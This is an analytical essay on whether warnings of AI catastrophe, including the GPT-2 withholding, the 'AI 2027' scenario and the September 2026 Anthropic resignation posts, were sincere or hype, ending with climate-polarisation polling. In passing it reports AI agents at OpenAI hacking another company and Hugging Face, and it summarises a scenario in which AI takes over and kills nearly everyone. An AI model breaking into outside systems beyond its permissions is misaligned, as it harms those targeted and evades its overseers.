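In March 2026, Marcus's *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* accused people who warn of doom of having brought it closer. They had said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was only a few years away, and they wanted to slow the technology down. Marcus argues that they instead gave the companies building it free publicity, made those companies rich on a promise the companies had not kept, and convinced the White House that the nation's survival depended on chatbots.

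Marcus's main example is a dispute between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary. By Marcus's account, Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or autonomous drones without human oversight. Hegseth then turned to OpenAI, which signed a contract that Marcus considers weak. Marcus suggests Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part" because of the hype. He also worries that the public will ignore the warnings when real AGI arrives.

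Marcus blames doomers for the error of believing the industry's claims too readily, though he calls the road to the present "(mostly) paved with good intentions." But he doesn't show that their warnings changed what investors or officials did. A general who watched an AI system write software or plan an operation could have wanted it without having heard of p(doom).

Part of his case is also out of date. He reprints a list from summer 2025 of things that language models could not do, including the remark that he could hardly find a field in which they acted without human help. The Los Angeles Times reports that in the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. This makes it less obvious that the earlier warnings were "oversold", though it doesn't prove that AGI is near.

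His argument might hold even if the warnings were accurate. A government told that a decisive technology is three years away would have the same reason to race for it whether or not the claim was true. If warnings did speed up the race, better estimates would not have solved the problem, and advocates would have to consider who was listening.

### Insiders who may be understating their fears

Some insiders say that the people who build AI understate how dangerous they believe it is. In a 2023 essay, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour argued that many people in AI safety privately wanted the race to superhuman AI stopped but publicly asked for milder measures to seem reasonable. In September 2026, Coxon wrote that company executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and that he had heard the same people "express fear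 privately".

Executives and researchers have a motive to understate the risk in public. An executive who told investors that the company's product might kill them would have trouble raising money, and a researcher who sounded hysterical would lose influence with officials. Public estimates could also be too low because of who agrees to give them. In a discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one commenter guessed that attaching names to answers favours lower estimates. Newspapers may offset this by choosing the most alarming figures available.

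Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he could have heard such conversations, but he named nobody and gave no private figures. People can also be more afraid in private without holding a higher estimate. An executive who calmly says "10%" on television might give the same figure with dread in private.

### Which charges are about honesty

The evidence mostly suggests that these people are sincere. According to AI Impacts, the median researcher in its surveys has put the chance of something like extinction at 5% or more since 2016, years before anyone got rich from chatbots. Respondents got a small payment and no publicity, so they had little reason to exaggerate. Swoboda and colleagues report that when Hinton left Google in 2023, he gave his concern about the devastating effects AI could have as a reason. It would be strange to leave a job over a danger he did not believe in.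 Sincere people can still be wrong, even for decades, and those who have built a career on a mistaken view may find it hard to give up.

Both sides have conflicts of interest, which are a reason to check their claims but don't show whose estimates are right. Among those who warn of catastrophe, employees of AI companies often own shares, and campaign groups depend on donors with the same fears. On the other side, Andreessen makes money from AI, and Nick Clegg was a senior executive at Meta when he dismissed much of the talk of future dangers as speculative.

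Andreessen and Sacks accuse advocates and companies of deliberately inflating p(doom), but neither produced a lower private estimate from anyone he accused. Narayanan and Kapoor, and Marcus, accuse people of error rather than dishonesty, so their arguments would stand even if every forecaster were honest. The charge that people dishonestly understate their estimates has slightly better support, because Coxon says he heard the private conversations himself. If he is right, some of the people accused of exaggerating have publicly understated their fears.

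## GPT-2, AI 2027 and the charge of crying wolf

Most estimates of p(doom) will go untested for decades. Two other AI warnings are easier to check, and critics cite both when they accuse AI safety researchers of crying wolf. In 2019 OpenAI held back a language model called GPT-2 because people might misuse it. In 2025 a group of forecasters published "AI 2027", a scenario whose title includes a year that readers can check it against.

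### What OpenAI said about GPT-2

GPT-2 was a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI trained it on eight million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications*, a blog post of 14 February 2019, that it would release only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, automate abusive posts and produce spam.

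The post did not mention extinction and had plenty of caveats. OpenAI reported that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water and usually needed a few tries to produce a good sample. The company knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped the delay would give people time to discuss the consequences. It wrote of its decision to withhold the model that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

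The next day the Independent published an article by Cockburn (2019), *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*. OpenAI had not used those words. The paraphrase is defensible, since a company that withholds a model for fear of misuse must think it too dangerous to release for the moment. But a reader who sees only the headline might imagine a danger worse than spam. Cockburn quoted OpenAI's actual reasons further down, though not its doubts about the decision.

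The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called a similar headline "overwrought". IEEE Spectrum's *For Centuries, People Dreamed of a Machine That Can Produce Language* describes an "overblown reaction in the media", but reports that some people blamed OpenAI for promoting itself.

### Nine months without much misuse

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile its staff watched online forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reports that the staff found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no sign that anyone had done it. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and their discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the launch had prompted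 the discussions, so the warning may briefly have interested the people it was about.

They concluded that threats from less skilled users were "not as immediate as we previously thought", but could not rule out misuse by governments, which are much harder to observe. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The model did have some of the abilities that OpenAI feared. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda, and people in a Cornell survey gave its text an average of 6.91 out of 10 for credibility.

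A group at Brown University published a similar model before the nine months were up, so it is hard to argue that the delay itself prevented the harm. Connor Leahy, later of Conjecture, also replicated GPT-2 as a student in Munich. He planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, reviewed the episode in a 2024 essay, *GPT2, Five Years On*. He wrote that every misuse on the list had since happened, but mostly with much later and far better systems, and that the effects so far had been less significant than he and his colleagues expected. They had also missed what he considered probably the most disruptive use, churning out low-grade text to make money online.

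Clark thought they had gone wrong by asking what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the model. Few organisations had OpenAI's skills, and misuse spread only when the tools became simple enough for anyone to use. He regretted that they had run an experiment to test only one of their fears, about fake news. He also suspected that withholding the model had led more people to copy it because they wanted to "prove us wrong". By his rough estimate, training such a model cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 five years later, so no company could have kept the technology scarce for long.

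Clark's account suggests that OpenAI sincerely overestimated how soon the harm would come and how bad it would be. Clark was not neutral, since he had helped make the original decision. By 2024 he was also at Anthropic, and his conclusion that governments should be wary of licensing AI developers would suit many AI companies. But his account matches what OpenAI published in 2019, when it stated its doubts at the outset and reported nine months later that it had found little misuse.

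### "Scare, hype, release"

Critics revived the story in April 2026, when Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* noted that no major developer had made such a decision since GPT-2. Two months later Anthropic began selling a version with safeguards. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, pointed out that Clark and two other Anthropic founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, had helped write the GPT-2 post. He accused them of repeating the same "scare, hype, release" tactic for seven years.

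The later release is weak evidence that the danger was invented. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic had said in April that it planned to develop safeguards first and then make models of this class broadly available. The overlap in authors also does not show whether they invent dangers or believe in them, since they would issue more than one warning in either case.

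The evidence for the danger was also much stronger than in 2019. By Anthropic's own figures, Mythos produced 181 working attacks on one test with flaws in the Firefox browser, while the company's previous model had managed two in several hundred attempts. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had early access, found that Mythos succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time. The institute's test systems had few defences, and Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the result to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. He told Scientific American that organisations rarely lose money "by predicting calamity", and that Mythos was "a big deal" but unlikely to be the end of the world.

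The software developer Simon Willison shared some of Marcus's suspicion. The Decoder quotes him as saying that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he expected that Anthropic's caution was justified this time. This is one developer's opinion and isn't evidence of how the public reacted.

### What "AI 2027" predicted

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote "AI 2027" with the forecaster Eli Lifland, the blogger Scott Alexander and two others. "AI 2027" follows a fictional American company that by March 2027 has an AI better at programming than the best humans. The company uses copies of it for AI research, each generation helps build the next, and by the end of the year the AIs are far more capable than people at everything. In one of the story's two endings, the company slows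 down and people keep control, while in the other it races ahead and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, a magazine article from August 2025, says that Vice President J. D. Vance had read the scenario. The article suggests that open letters are easier to dismiss than a long report with data and appendices, though it calls these features "academic ornamentation".

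When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI as advanced as the story's was 2028, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Both thought 2027 was probably too early, so critics considered the title misleading. The forecasters explained that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. His estimate moved to 2028 before they finished, but they still considered 2027 the most likely year.

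That explanation is believable, but more so for Kokotajlo, whose median was only a year later than the year in the title, than for Lifland, whose median was several years later. The forecasters could also have predicted that far more people would see the title than read about the medians. "AI 2028" would have been just as striking and closer to what the lead author believed.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

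OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users found it less impressive than they had hoped. David Sacks, the White House adviser who later accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, said the doomers had been wrong about a rapid take-off. His colleague Sriram Krishnan similarly dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent.

GPT-5 was a poor test of the scenario, which had described the AI agents of mid-2025 as unreliable and placed the decisive advances in 2027 or later. But it was some evidence about the pace of progress, and the forecasters moved their dates back. By November, Kokotajlo was giving a date of around 2030. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, which made a revised median estimate sound like a change to a firm prediction.

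In April 2026 the forecasters changed direction and predicted an earlier arrival for an "automated coder", an AI able to replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. These dates are not directly comparable with those from 2025, some of which referred to AGI more generally.

The group also graded its own scenario against events, estimating first that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace and later at about 75%. The scenario places the superhuman programmer in March 2027, 23 months after publication. By simple arithmetic, getting there would take about 35 months at 65% of that pace, until March 2028, and about 31 months at 75%, until November 2027.

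This arithmetic is crude because AI speeds up its own development in the scenario, so a slow start would delay the later stages by more. The forecasters also graded their own predictions and chose which measures to count. Even so, by reporting 65% they plainly admitted that the world was behind their schedule, though the error was much smaller than Sacks's verdict implied.

### Whether AI safety researchers have cried wolf

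Some AI safety researchers worry that forecasts with short deadlines will discredit the whole field if the deadlines pass uneventfully. Journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed Hinton, Kokotajlo and others about this for MIT Technology Review after the release of GPT-5. In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, he introduces them as explaining "why they're still worried".

The accusation of crying wolf was already common before "AI 2027". At a New York Times event in late 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said people were starting to discount safety advocates' predictions because companies kept releasing new systems without the world ending. Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist on the same panel, said people had once expected trains and electricity to end the world too.

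One safety advocate checked these claims in an essay for an online forum. She found that Victorian doctors had speculated that the motion of trains might drive passengers insane, and that New Yorkers had objected to overhead electric cables after several people were electrocuted. She found no evidence that anyone credible had expected either technology to cause human extinction. In 2008 a man sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly rejected that idea, whereas many AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously.

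Her most useful comparison is with the millennium bug. Programmers feared that computers storing years as two digits would fail in January 2000. They spent years fixing the software, little went wrong, and many people decided the danger had been imaginary. Like the case of the ozone layer, it shows that an accurate warning can lead people to prevent the harm. But programmers knew how to fix the bug, and governments were confident before the date that the fixes were in place, whereas no one has a comparable fix for superintelligent AI.

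She also asked on social media for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, and received none that met her standard. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of her followers agreed with her, so this was not a thorough search. Some replies identified proposals that looked excessive in hindsight. In 2023 one non-profit had called for strict controls on models above a threshold of training computation that existing models had already passed without disaster. She pointed out that proposing a precaution is different from predicting a catastrophe, but the difference may not matter to people who hear only that a model was supposed to be dangerous.

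By her own test, critics could fairly say that safety advocates had cried wolf if AI capable of taking power from humanity did not appear within ten years. She advised forecasters to stress their uncertainty in the meantime. A reader replied that hedged language rarely produces urgent political action. He put the chance of doom at about 90% if anyone built AGI, and was willing to lose his reputation if the world survived. He faced the same bind as Schneider, who had hoped not to have to choose.

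### What a revised forecast should cost

A later date doesn't necessarily mean that a forecaster was wrong. Suppose she thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived already. Her median is then about three years away. After a year without AGI, her median is still about three years away, so her date is a year later although she has not changed her mind. Kokotajlo's date moved about two years later in the seven months after publication, more than the passage of time can explain, so he had changed his mind.

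Changing his forecast should not damage Kokotajlo's credibility much if he was responding to evidence. The direction of the changes is more informative. A forecaster who expects her next revision to be towards a later date should make it now, so an honest forecaster's revisions should not keep going in the same direction. Kokotajlo moved his forecasts to later dates in 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026. An advocate who cared only about causing alarm would have had no reason to publish the later dates, especially when White House officials were already saying he was wrong. But moving a median by well over a year in a few months supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that such forecasts rest on very little.

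If 2027 ends without superintelligence, the loss of credibility should again be modest. Suppose a listener thinks two forecasters are equally likely to be right, one who gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving by then and one who gave it 5%. By the same calculation as for p(doom), her confidence in the first should fall from 50% to 39%. A listener who knows only the title "AI 2027" may stop believing the first forecaster altogether.

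Nobody seems to have measured how audiences responded to the revisions. The claims that the revisions damaged trust come from commentators and worried safety researchers, and there appears to be no published poll of the same people's views on AI forecasters before and after the dates moved. Sacks's reaction is weak evidence of lost trust, since there is little sign that he trusted the forecasters to begin with. A better test would be to survey people who had read the scenario and taken it seriously, such as congressional staff, and survey them again in January 2028.

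## The extinction warnings from Anthropic researchers in September 2026

"AI 2027" included data and appendices. The warnings that brought the idea of extinction by AI to a mass audience in September 2026 were a few short posts on X, and the researchers who posted them gave no calculations.

### From a resignation to *Newsnight*

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked there for four months, after more than two years at OpenAI. At both companies he researched pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In a thread on X, he accused both of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. His most repeated line was that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade.

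Hubinger replied the same day that Coxon was right, and estimated the risk at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence (making it reliably do what people intend) and was "not clearly on track" to have one. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) also quotes him saying the risk from present models is low. His worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors until one is superintelligent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come within a few years.

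On 9 September, Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton whether he agreed with Hubinger's figure. He called 10% "not unreasonable" and said it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* Derbyshire replied, "Wow... oh my God."

Coxon's post soon had more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, and Hubinger's had 37.2 million by the time Marcus reproduced it on 10 September. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so fewer people saw the posts than these figures suggest. Readers could judge the warnings by recent incidents as well as the stated odds. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* recounts that AI models OpenAI was testing had broken into another company, Hugging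 Face, in July, and that Anthropic and Meta had since admitted to hacks by their own AI tools.

### What Coxon and Hubinger knew

Coxon's best-known sentence is a claim about his colleagues' beliefs, which he was well placed to know. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he told WIRED that people at Anthropic called the next year or two "endgame" and "crunch time". Hubinger and Marks then confirmed his account under their own names. Marks added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned, which an anonymous staff survey could check.

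Coxon's sentence was still too broad. In the same thread he wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If so, many of the people building AI did not sincerely believe what he attributed to them, or had not thought much about it. Hubinger and Marks both work on safety at Anthropic, so they could not vouch for what people at OpenAI believed.

Coxon had less evidence that his colleagues were right. He told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", because today's models might damage infrastructure but could not outsmart humanity. When the interviewer asked how extinction could happen, he pointed to the attack on Hugging Face. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) says the interviewer should have asked Coxon whether he had anything else, since anyone who followed the news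 could have told the same story. Ball also cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off the model's usual safeguards against hacking and that its engineers could have shut the model down if they had been watching. The attack is good evidence that companies can lose track of what their models are doing, but much weaker evidence that a later model would kill everyone.

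Coxon also wrote that no other human activity was as dangerous. Science and Culture Today, a conservative site, asked, "Not even nuclear war?" He made no comparison in the thread that would answer the question.

Hubinger did not explain his figure in his posts, and Ball thinks it "seems plucked out of thin air". Since Hubinger considers present models a low risk, nearly all of his 10% must come from superintelligence. If he thinks there is an even chance someone builds it within ten years, he must think it would kill everyone more than one time in five. If he is sure someone will build it, he only has to think it would kill everyone one time in ten. His posts don't show which of these very different beliefs about the technology he holds.

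Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, calls such estimates "prophecies" because each one depends on assumptions that nobody can test. The Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) describes a study in which he and his colleagues examined how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that causing extinction in these ways would be very hard but "cannot be ruled out". Vermeer's objection also applies to very low estimates, which depend on assumptions about machines that do not exist yet.

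Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in September that Hinton's figure was not based on science or research. Hinton replied in a Guardian interview, which DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* reported in Chinese on 15 October. He said he was not making a prediction and gave a number only to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. Nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of overturning, he said.

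This means that Hinton's 10% is a rough way of saying "seriously worried". Someone who uses it to calculate whether a costly precaution is worthwhile is treating it as more precise than he does. But this is not an admission of strategic exaggeration, because he has never given a lower figure as his real belief, and he rejected 1% as foolish.

### Alarm, mistake or marketing

People who call the warnings marketing argue that a technology able to kill everyone must be very powerful, and that investors want to own powerful technology. Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, urged readers not to treat the industry as the most trustworthy guide to AI's future. The timing also looked suspicious because Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public.

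Coxon's finances are the best evidence against this explanation in his case. Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before they can keep their shares. Coxon left after four, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Someone who wanted to profit from a scare could have waited until November to post the same thread.

He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he would gain if alarm raised the value of the whole industry. But his thread portrayed OpenAI's staff as less aware of the danger than Anthropic's, and in interviews he suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models. Neither would obviously raise OpenAI's share price. He may have gained in other ways, since a famous whistleblower can expect invitations and job offers.

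Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but worried that it would do so under pressure. Accusing the company of having already done so would have helped his cause, and outsiders could hardly have checked the claim, so someone willing to exaggerate might have made it.

None of this is evidence about Hubinger, who kept his job. His post is more relevant, because in it he told the public, including potential investors, that his employer had no plan for controlling the technology it was trying to build. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that his warning might complicate the share offering, which is a reason to doubt that it was meant as an advertisement.

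The offering went ahead despite the warnings. Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, wrote on 20 November that Anthropic's new investors could not complain that Amodei had failed to warn them. Her employer, Channel 4 News, reported that the company's value had risen above $2 trillion. Axios had mentioned $2 trillion as a possible valuation in September, so there is no obvious sign that the warnings helped or hurt the valuation, though nobody knows what investors would have paid without them.

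The company's own warning is harder to interpret. In late September, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that a leaked copy of Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a share offering to investors, warned of "existential risks to humanity". This doesn't prove that the company believes the warning, even though executives can face lawsuits over a misleading prospectus. Investors usually sue over a risk that the company left out, and seldom over one that it listed but that never happened, so lawyers have good reason to include even dangers that the executives consider remote.

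Warnings of this kind had also been public for years. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before Anthropic existed. A plan to promote the 2026 offering can't explain those earlier warnings. Even so, the industry may have a long-standing habit of talking up its own power, which happened to be useful in September.

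Others thought Hubinger had simply communicated badly, which is compatible with sincerity. Several details fit this view. He wrote to the public much as he might have written to a colleague, with an exclamation mark, and he left the reassuring point about present models, which a press officer would have put first, for a follow-up that fewer people probably saw.

The simplest and most complete explanation for the warnings is that the alarm was sincere, and two of the harshest critics accept it. Ball thinks both men acted in good faith. Marcus sees good reason to think that at least some companies really believe such warnings, which he finds terrifying because they carry on anyway.

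### What the critics objected to

In Prospect, Ball complained mainly that the AI industry had set the terms of debate by cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand. As a result, he argued, journalists treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities on human extinction because they build AI, and put critics in what he called the "sceptics box". He quoted Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, as saying that regulations built around "a future fantasy" neglect the technology people already have.

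Ball is right that building language models does not make someone an expert on how a species dies out. His account of where the idea of extinction by AI came from is less convincing, because he names Bostrom and Stephen Hawking among those who spread it, and neither ran an AI company. In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that extinction headlines distract readers from present harms, although politicians with limited time may be easier to distract.

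Marcus repeated his complaint from March that warnings of doom had enriched the leading AI companies, and added that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever someone predicts the end of the world. He still offered no evidence that investors respond in this way. He made a stronger point when he asked how a superintelligence that wanted to kill people would manage to kill everyone. He had never seen a good answer, and Coxon had not tried to give one. On *Newsnight*, Hinton mentioned engineered viruses, cyberattacks and the chaos an AI could cause just by talking to people. Any of these might kill a great many people, but showing that nobody would survive takes a further argument.

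Gary Marcus objected to the claim of extinction, but he agreed that AI is dangerous. On 5 October he told Fox Business that AI would kill people, and that self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks were not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

Jones (2026) makes the credibility argument most directly in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published by Pull the Plug, a British campaign against the AI industry. He calls the warnings "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology. He writes that when he hears of a new catastrophe, he has "no idea whether it's actually catastrophic or whether an IPO lurks around the corner". He wants regulation himself, but suspects that calls for it are attempts to raise costs for smaller rivals. He also believes that AI could attack infrastructure or help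 build biological weapons, and fears that hyperbole makes people take those dangers less seriously.

This is what the reputation model predicts for a listener who can't tell honest advocates from those who always warn. But Jones describes his own reaction and assumes that the public shares it, which polls would have to test. He also lists past failures, including Bill Gates's forecast that spam would disappear within two years, Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse and Elon Musk's planned landing on Mars. These were hopeful promises by people with something to sell, so they are a reason to doubt the industry's promises, and only indirectly its warnings.

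Some conservative writers saw the warnings as part of a plot. In *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, Strom (2026) wrote that the AI companies wanted to form a cartel too big to fail, and that Democrats would rescue them in exchange for control over what AI tells people. He called this "the COVID playbook", arguing that terrified people accept things they would normally refuse. He had titled another post "The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up Into One Package".

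These are poor examples of imaginary dangers. The millennium bug was real until programmers fixed it, the planet has warmed roughly as scientists expected, and Covid killed millions of people. Strom's point about fear is more reasonable. Carissa Véliz also worries that frightened people hand over power, but her explanation does not require a conspiracy. Strom gave no evidence that Coxon or Hubinger was part of one. Even Coxon's proposed ban would both help and hurt a cartel, because it would protect the leading companies' position but stop them from selling anything better.

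Science and Culture Today quotes Jay Richards telling people not to take seriously anyone who claims to calculate a probability of extinction by AI. He argued that modellers can't accurately predict even future temperatures, which is at least a well-defined problem. His example counts against him, because the IPCC's past temperature projections have been fairly accurate. But he is right that extinction by AI is a much less well-defined problem.

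### Alexander's answer to Pinker

Scott Alexander, who helped write "AI 2027", published an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, one of the best-known sceptics. Pinker had argued that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise indefinitely, whereas any real system is good at some problems and bad at others.

Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, however one defines the word. He cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores across many tests, so models that are better at one task tend to be better at the rest. He also recalled that sceptics had pointed to GPT-3's inability to add one trophy to two, which GPT-4 could do. He accepted that progress will level off eventually, but saw no reason for it to do so just below the human level.

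He compared Pinker's objection to the argument in a 2017 joke paper that machines could never be larger than people because size has many dimensions. A snake is longer than a person but not as tall, yet nobody doubts that a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

This is a strong reply to the claim that superintelligence is a confused idea, but it is not enough to support Hubinger's estimate. A machine could be far more capable than people without wanting to kill them or being able to kill them all, so readers who accept everything Alexander says about progress could still put the risk well below 10%.

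### What the warnings changed

The warnings' clearest effect was on public discussion. Derbyshire put Hubinger's figure to Hinton the day after Coxon resigned, and by the end of the month, the Los Angeles Times reported, politicians had "fallen over each other" to propose laws restraining AI research. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence and called a briefing for senators, used the warnings as an argument, telling *Newsnight* that one would have to be a "moron" to ignore the experts. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) shows Hinton addressing a briefing at the Capitol on 16 September.

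Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to demand answers about the company's security lapses, above all the Hugging Face attack. He would have had reason to write even if Coxon had left quietly. In London, a Cabinet Office spokesperson responded to the affair by repeating that Britain would continue to test advanced models.

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and for governments to cooperate. He committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for others. Altman promised to do the same, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

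The idea in Amodei's essay predated the uproar, though the uproar may have affected when he published it. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Amodei's title is almost the same as the quoted phrase. In late August, according to TheWrap, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and more than 100 other companies signed another letter, calling for collective action to prepare for superintelligence.

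On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes an agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The warnings may have helped to produce the accord by making extinction a subject a president had to address. But the summer's hacks, the earlier letters and Amodei's essay also added pressure for an accord, and it came only three weeks after Coxon's thread, so the dates alone don't show how much each contributed. Testimony from officials about when the negotiations began and what prompted them would be better evidence. If work on the accord started in August, for instance, the posts could have hastened it but not caused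 it.

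## Partisan division over climate and AI warnings

Senator Sanders repeated the September warnings to argue for a ban on superintelligence, while President Trump opposed slowing AI down. If voters judge a danger by which politicians talk about it, many may stop listening even to accurate warnings. This has already happened with climate change in the United States, and some commentators blame advocates who overstated the danger.

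### One question since 1997

In 1997 the polling company Gallup first asked Americans whether the news generally exaggerates, underestimates or correctly reports the seriousness of global warming. *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows* (Dunlap, 2008) compares that year's answers by party with those from March 2008. Green Queen's *In Trump’s America, Only 14% of Republicans Call Climate Change A Threat* gives the party split for 2025, and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* gives the latest, from March 2026.

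| Year | Republicans who say "exaggerated" | Democrats | Gap in points | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 34% | 23% | 11 | 31% |
| 2008 | 59% | 18% | 41 | 35% |
| 2025 | 78% | 6% | 72 | 41% |
| 2026 | 71% | 3% | 68 | 32% |

The share of Americans who think accounts of global warming are exaggerated is about the same as in 1997, though it rose for a while. Roll Call's *Most Consider Global Warming Accounts are Exaggerated* (2014) quotes Gallup's finding that the share had stayed at or above 40% since 2009, a level it had never reached before. It was back to 33–34% by 2016–2018. Among Democrats it fell almost to zero, whereas a general loss of credibility would have raised it in both parties.

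Some of the gap may come from people changing parties rather than changing their minds. The Society Pages reports that Dunlap and his fellow sociologist Aaron McCright blame "party sorting", which covers both people who choose a party for its views on the issue and people who adopt the views of their party's leaders. If two parties of 100 members each started with the 1997 levels of suspicion, and 20 suspicious Democrats swapped places with 20 trusting Republicans, the suspicious share would become 54% among Republicans and 3% among Democrats without anyone changing an opinion. Swaps alone can't push the Republican share above 57%, because by then no suspicious Democrats are left. So unless many recruits were independents, a good number of Republicans must have changed their minds.

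Most of the rise in the share of Republicans who call climate news exaggerated came before the best-known climate exaggerations. Big Think's *Gallup* reports that 66% of Republicans held this view in Gallup's March 2009 poll. By then, 32 points of the 44-point rise between 1997 and 2025 had already occurred. The East Anglia emails leaked eight months later, the IPCC withdrew its glacier date in January 2010, and the "12 years" headline appeared in 2018. The emails did reduce trust among conservatives, but they can't have started the division. Ehrlich's failed famine forecasts don't explain it well either, because they were already old in 1997, when nearly equal shares of Republicans (47%) and Democrats (46%) thought the effects of global warming had begun.

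The question is also about the news, which people can distrust without distrusting scientists. Between 1997 and 2008, the share of Republicans who thought most scientists believed in global warming rose from 39% to 56%. Many Republicans had apparently heard what scientists thought and still considered the coverage exaggerated.

### Cues from the other party

Voters with little time to study an issue use politicians' stated positions, which political scientists call cues, as hints about what to think. When a cue comes from an opponent, voters may adopt the opposite position. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) argues that Republicans came to doubt climate science by reacting against cues from Democrats.

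Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and annual from 1986 to 2014. They then used software to search news coverage from the same period for messages from each party's politicians and for other things that might have affected opinion. If Democratic messages cause Republican doubt, an increase in the messages should come before an increase in doubt. In the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, they write that the messages did increase first.

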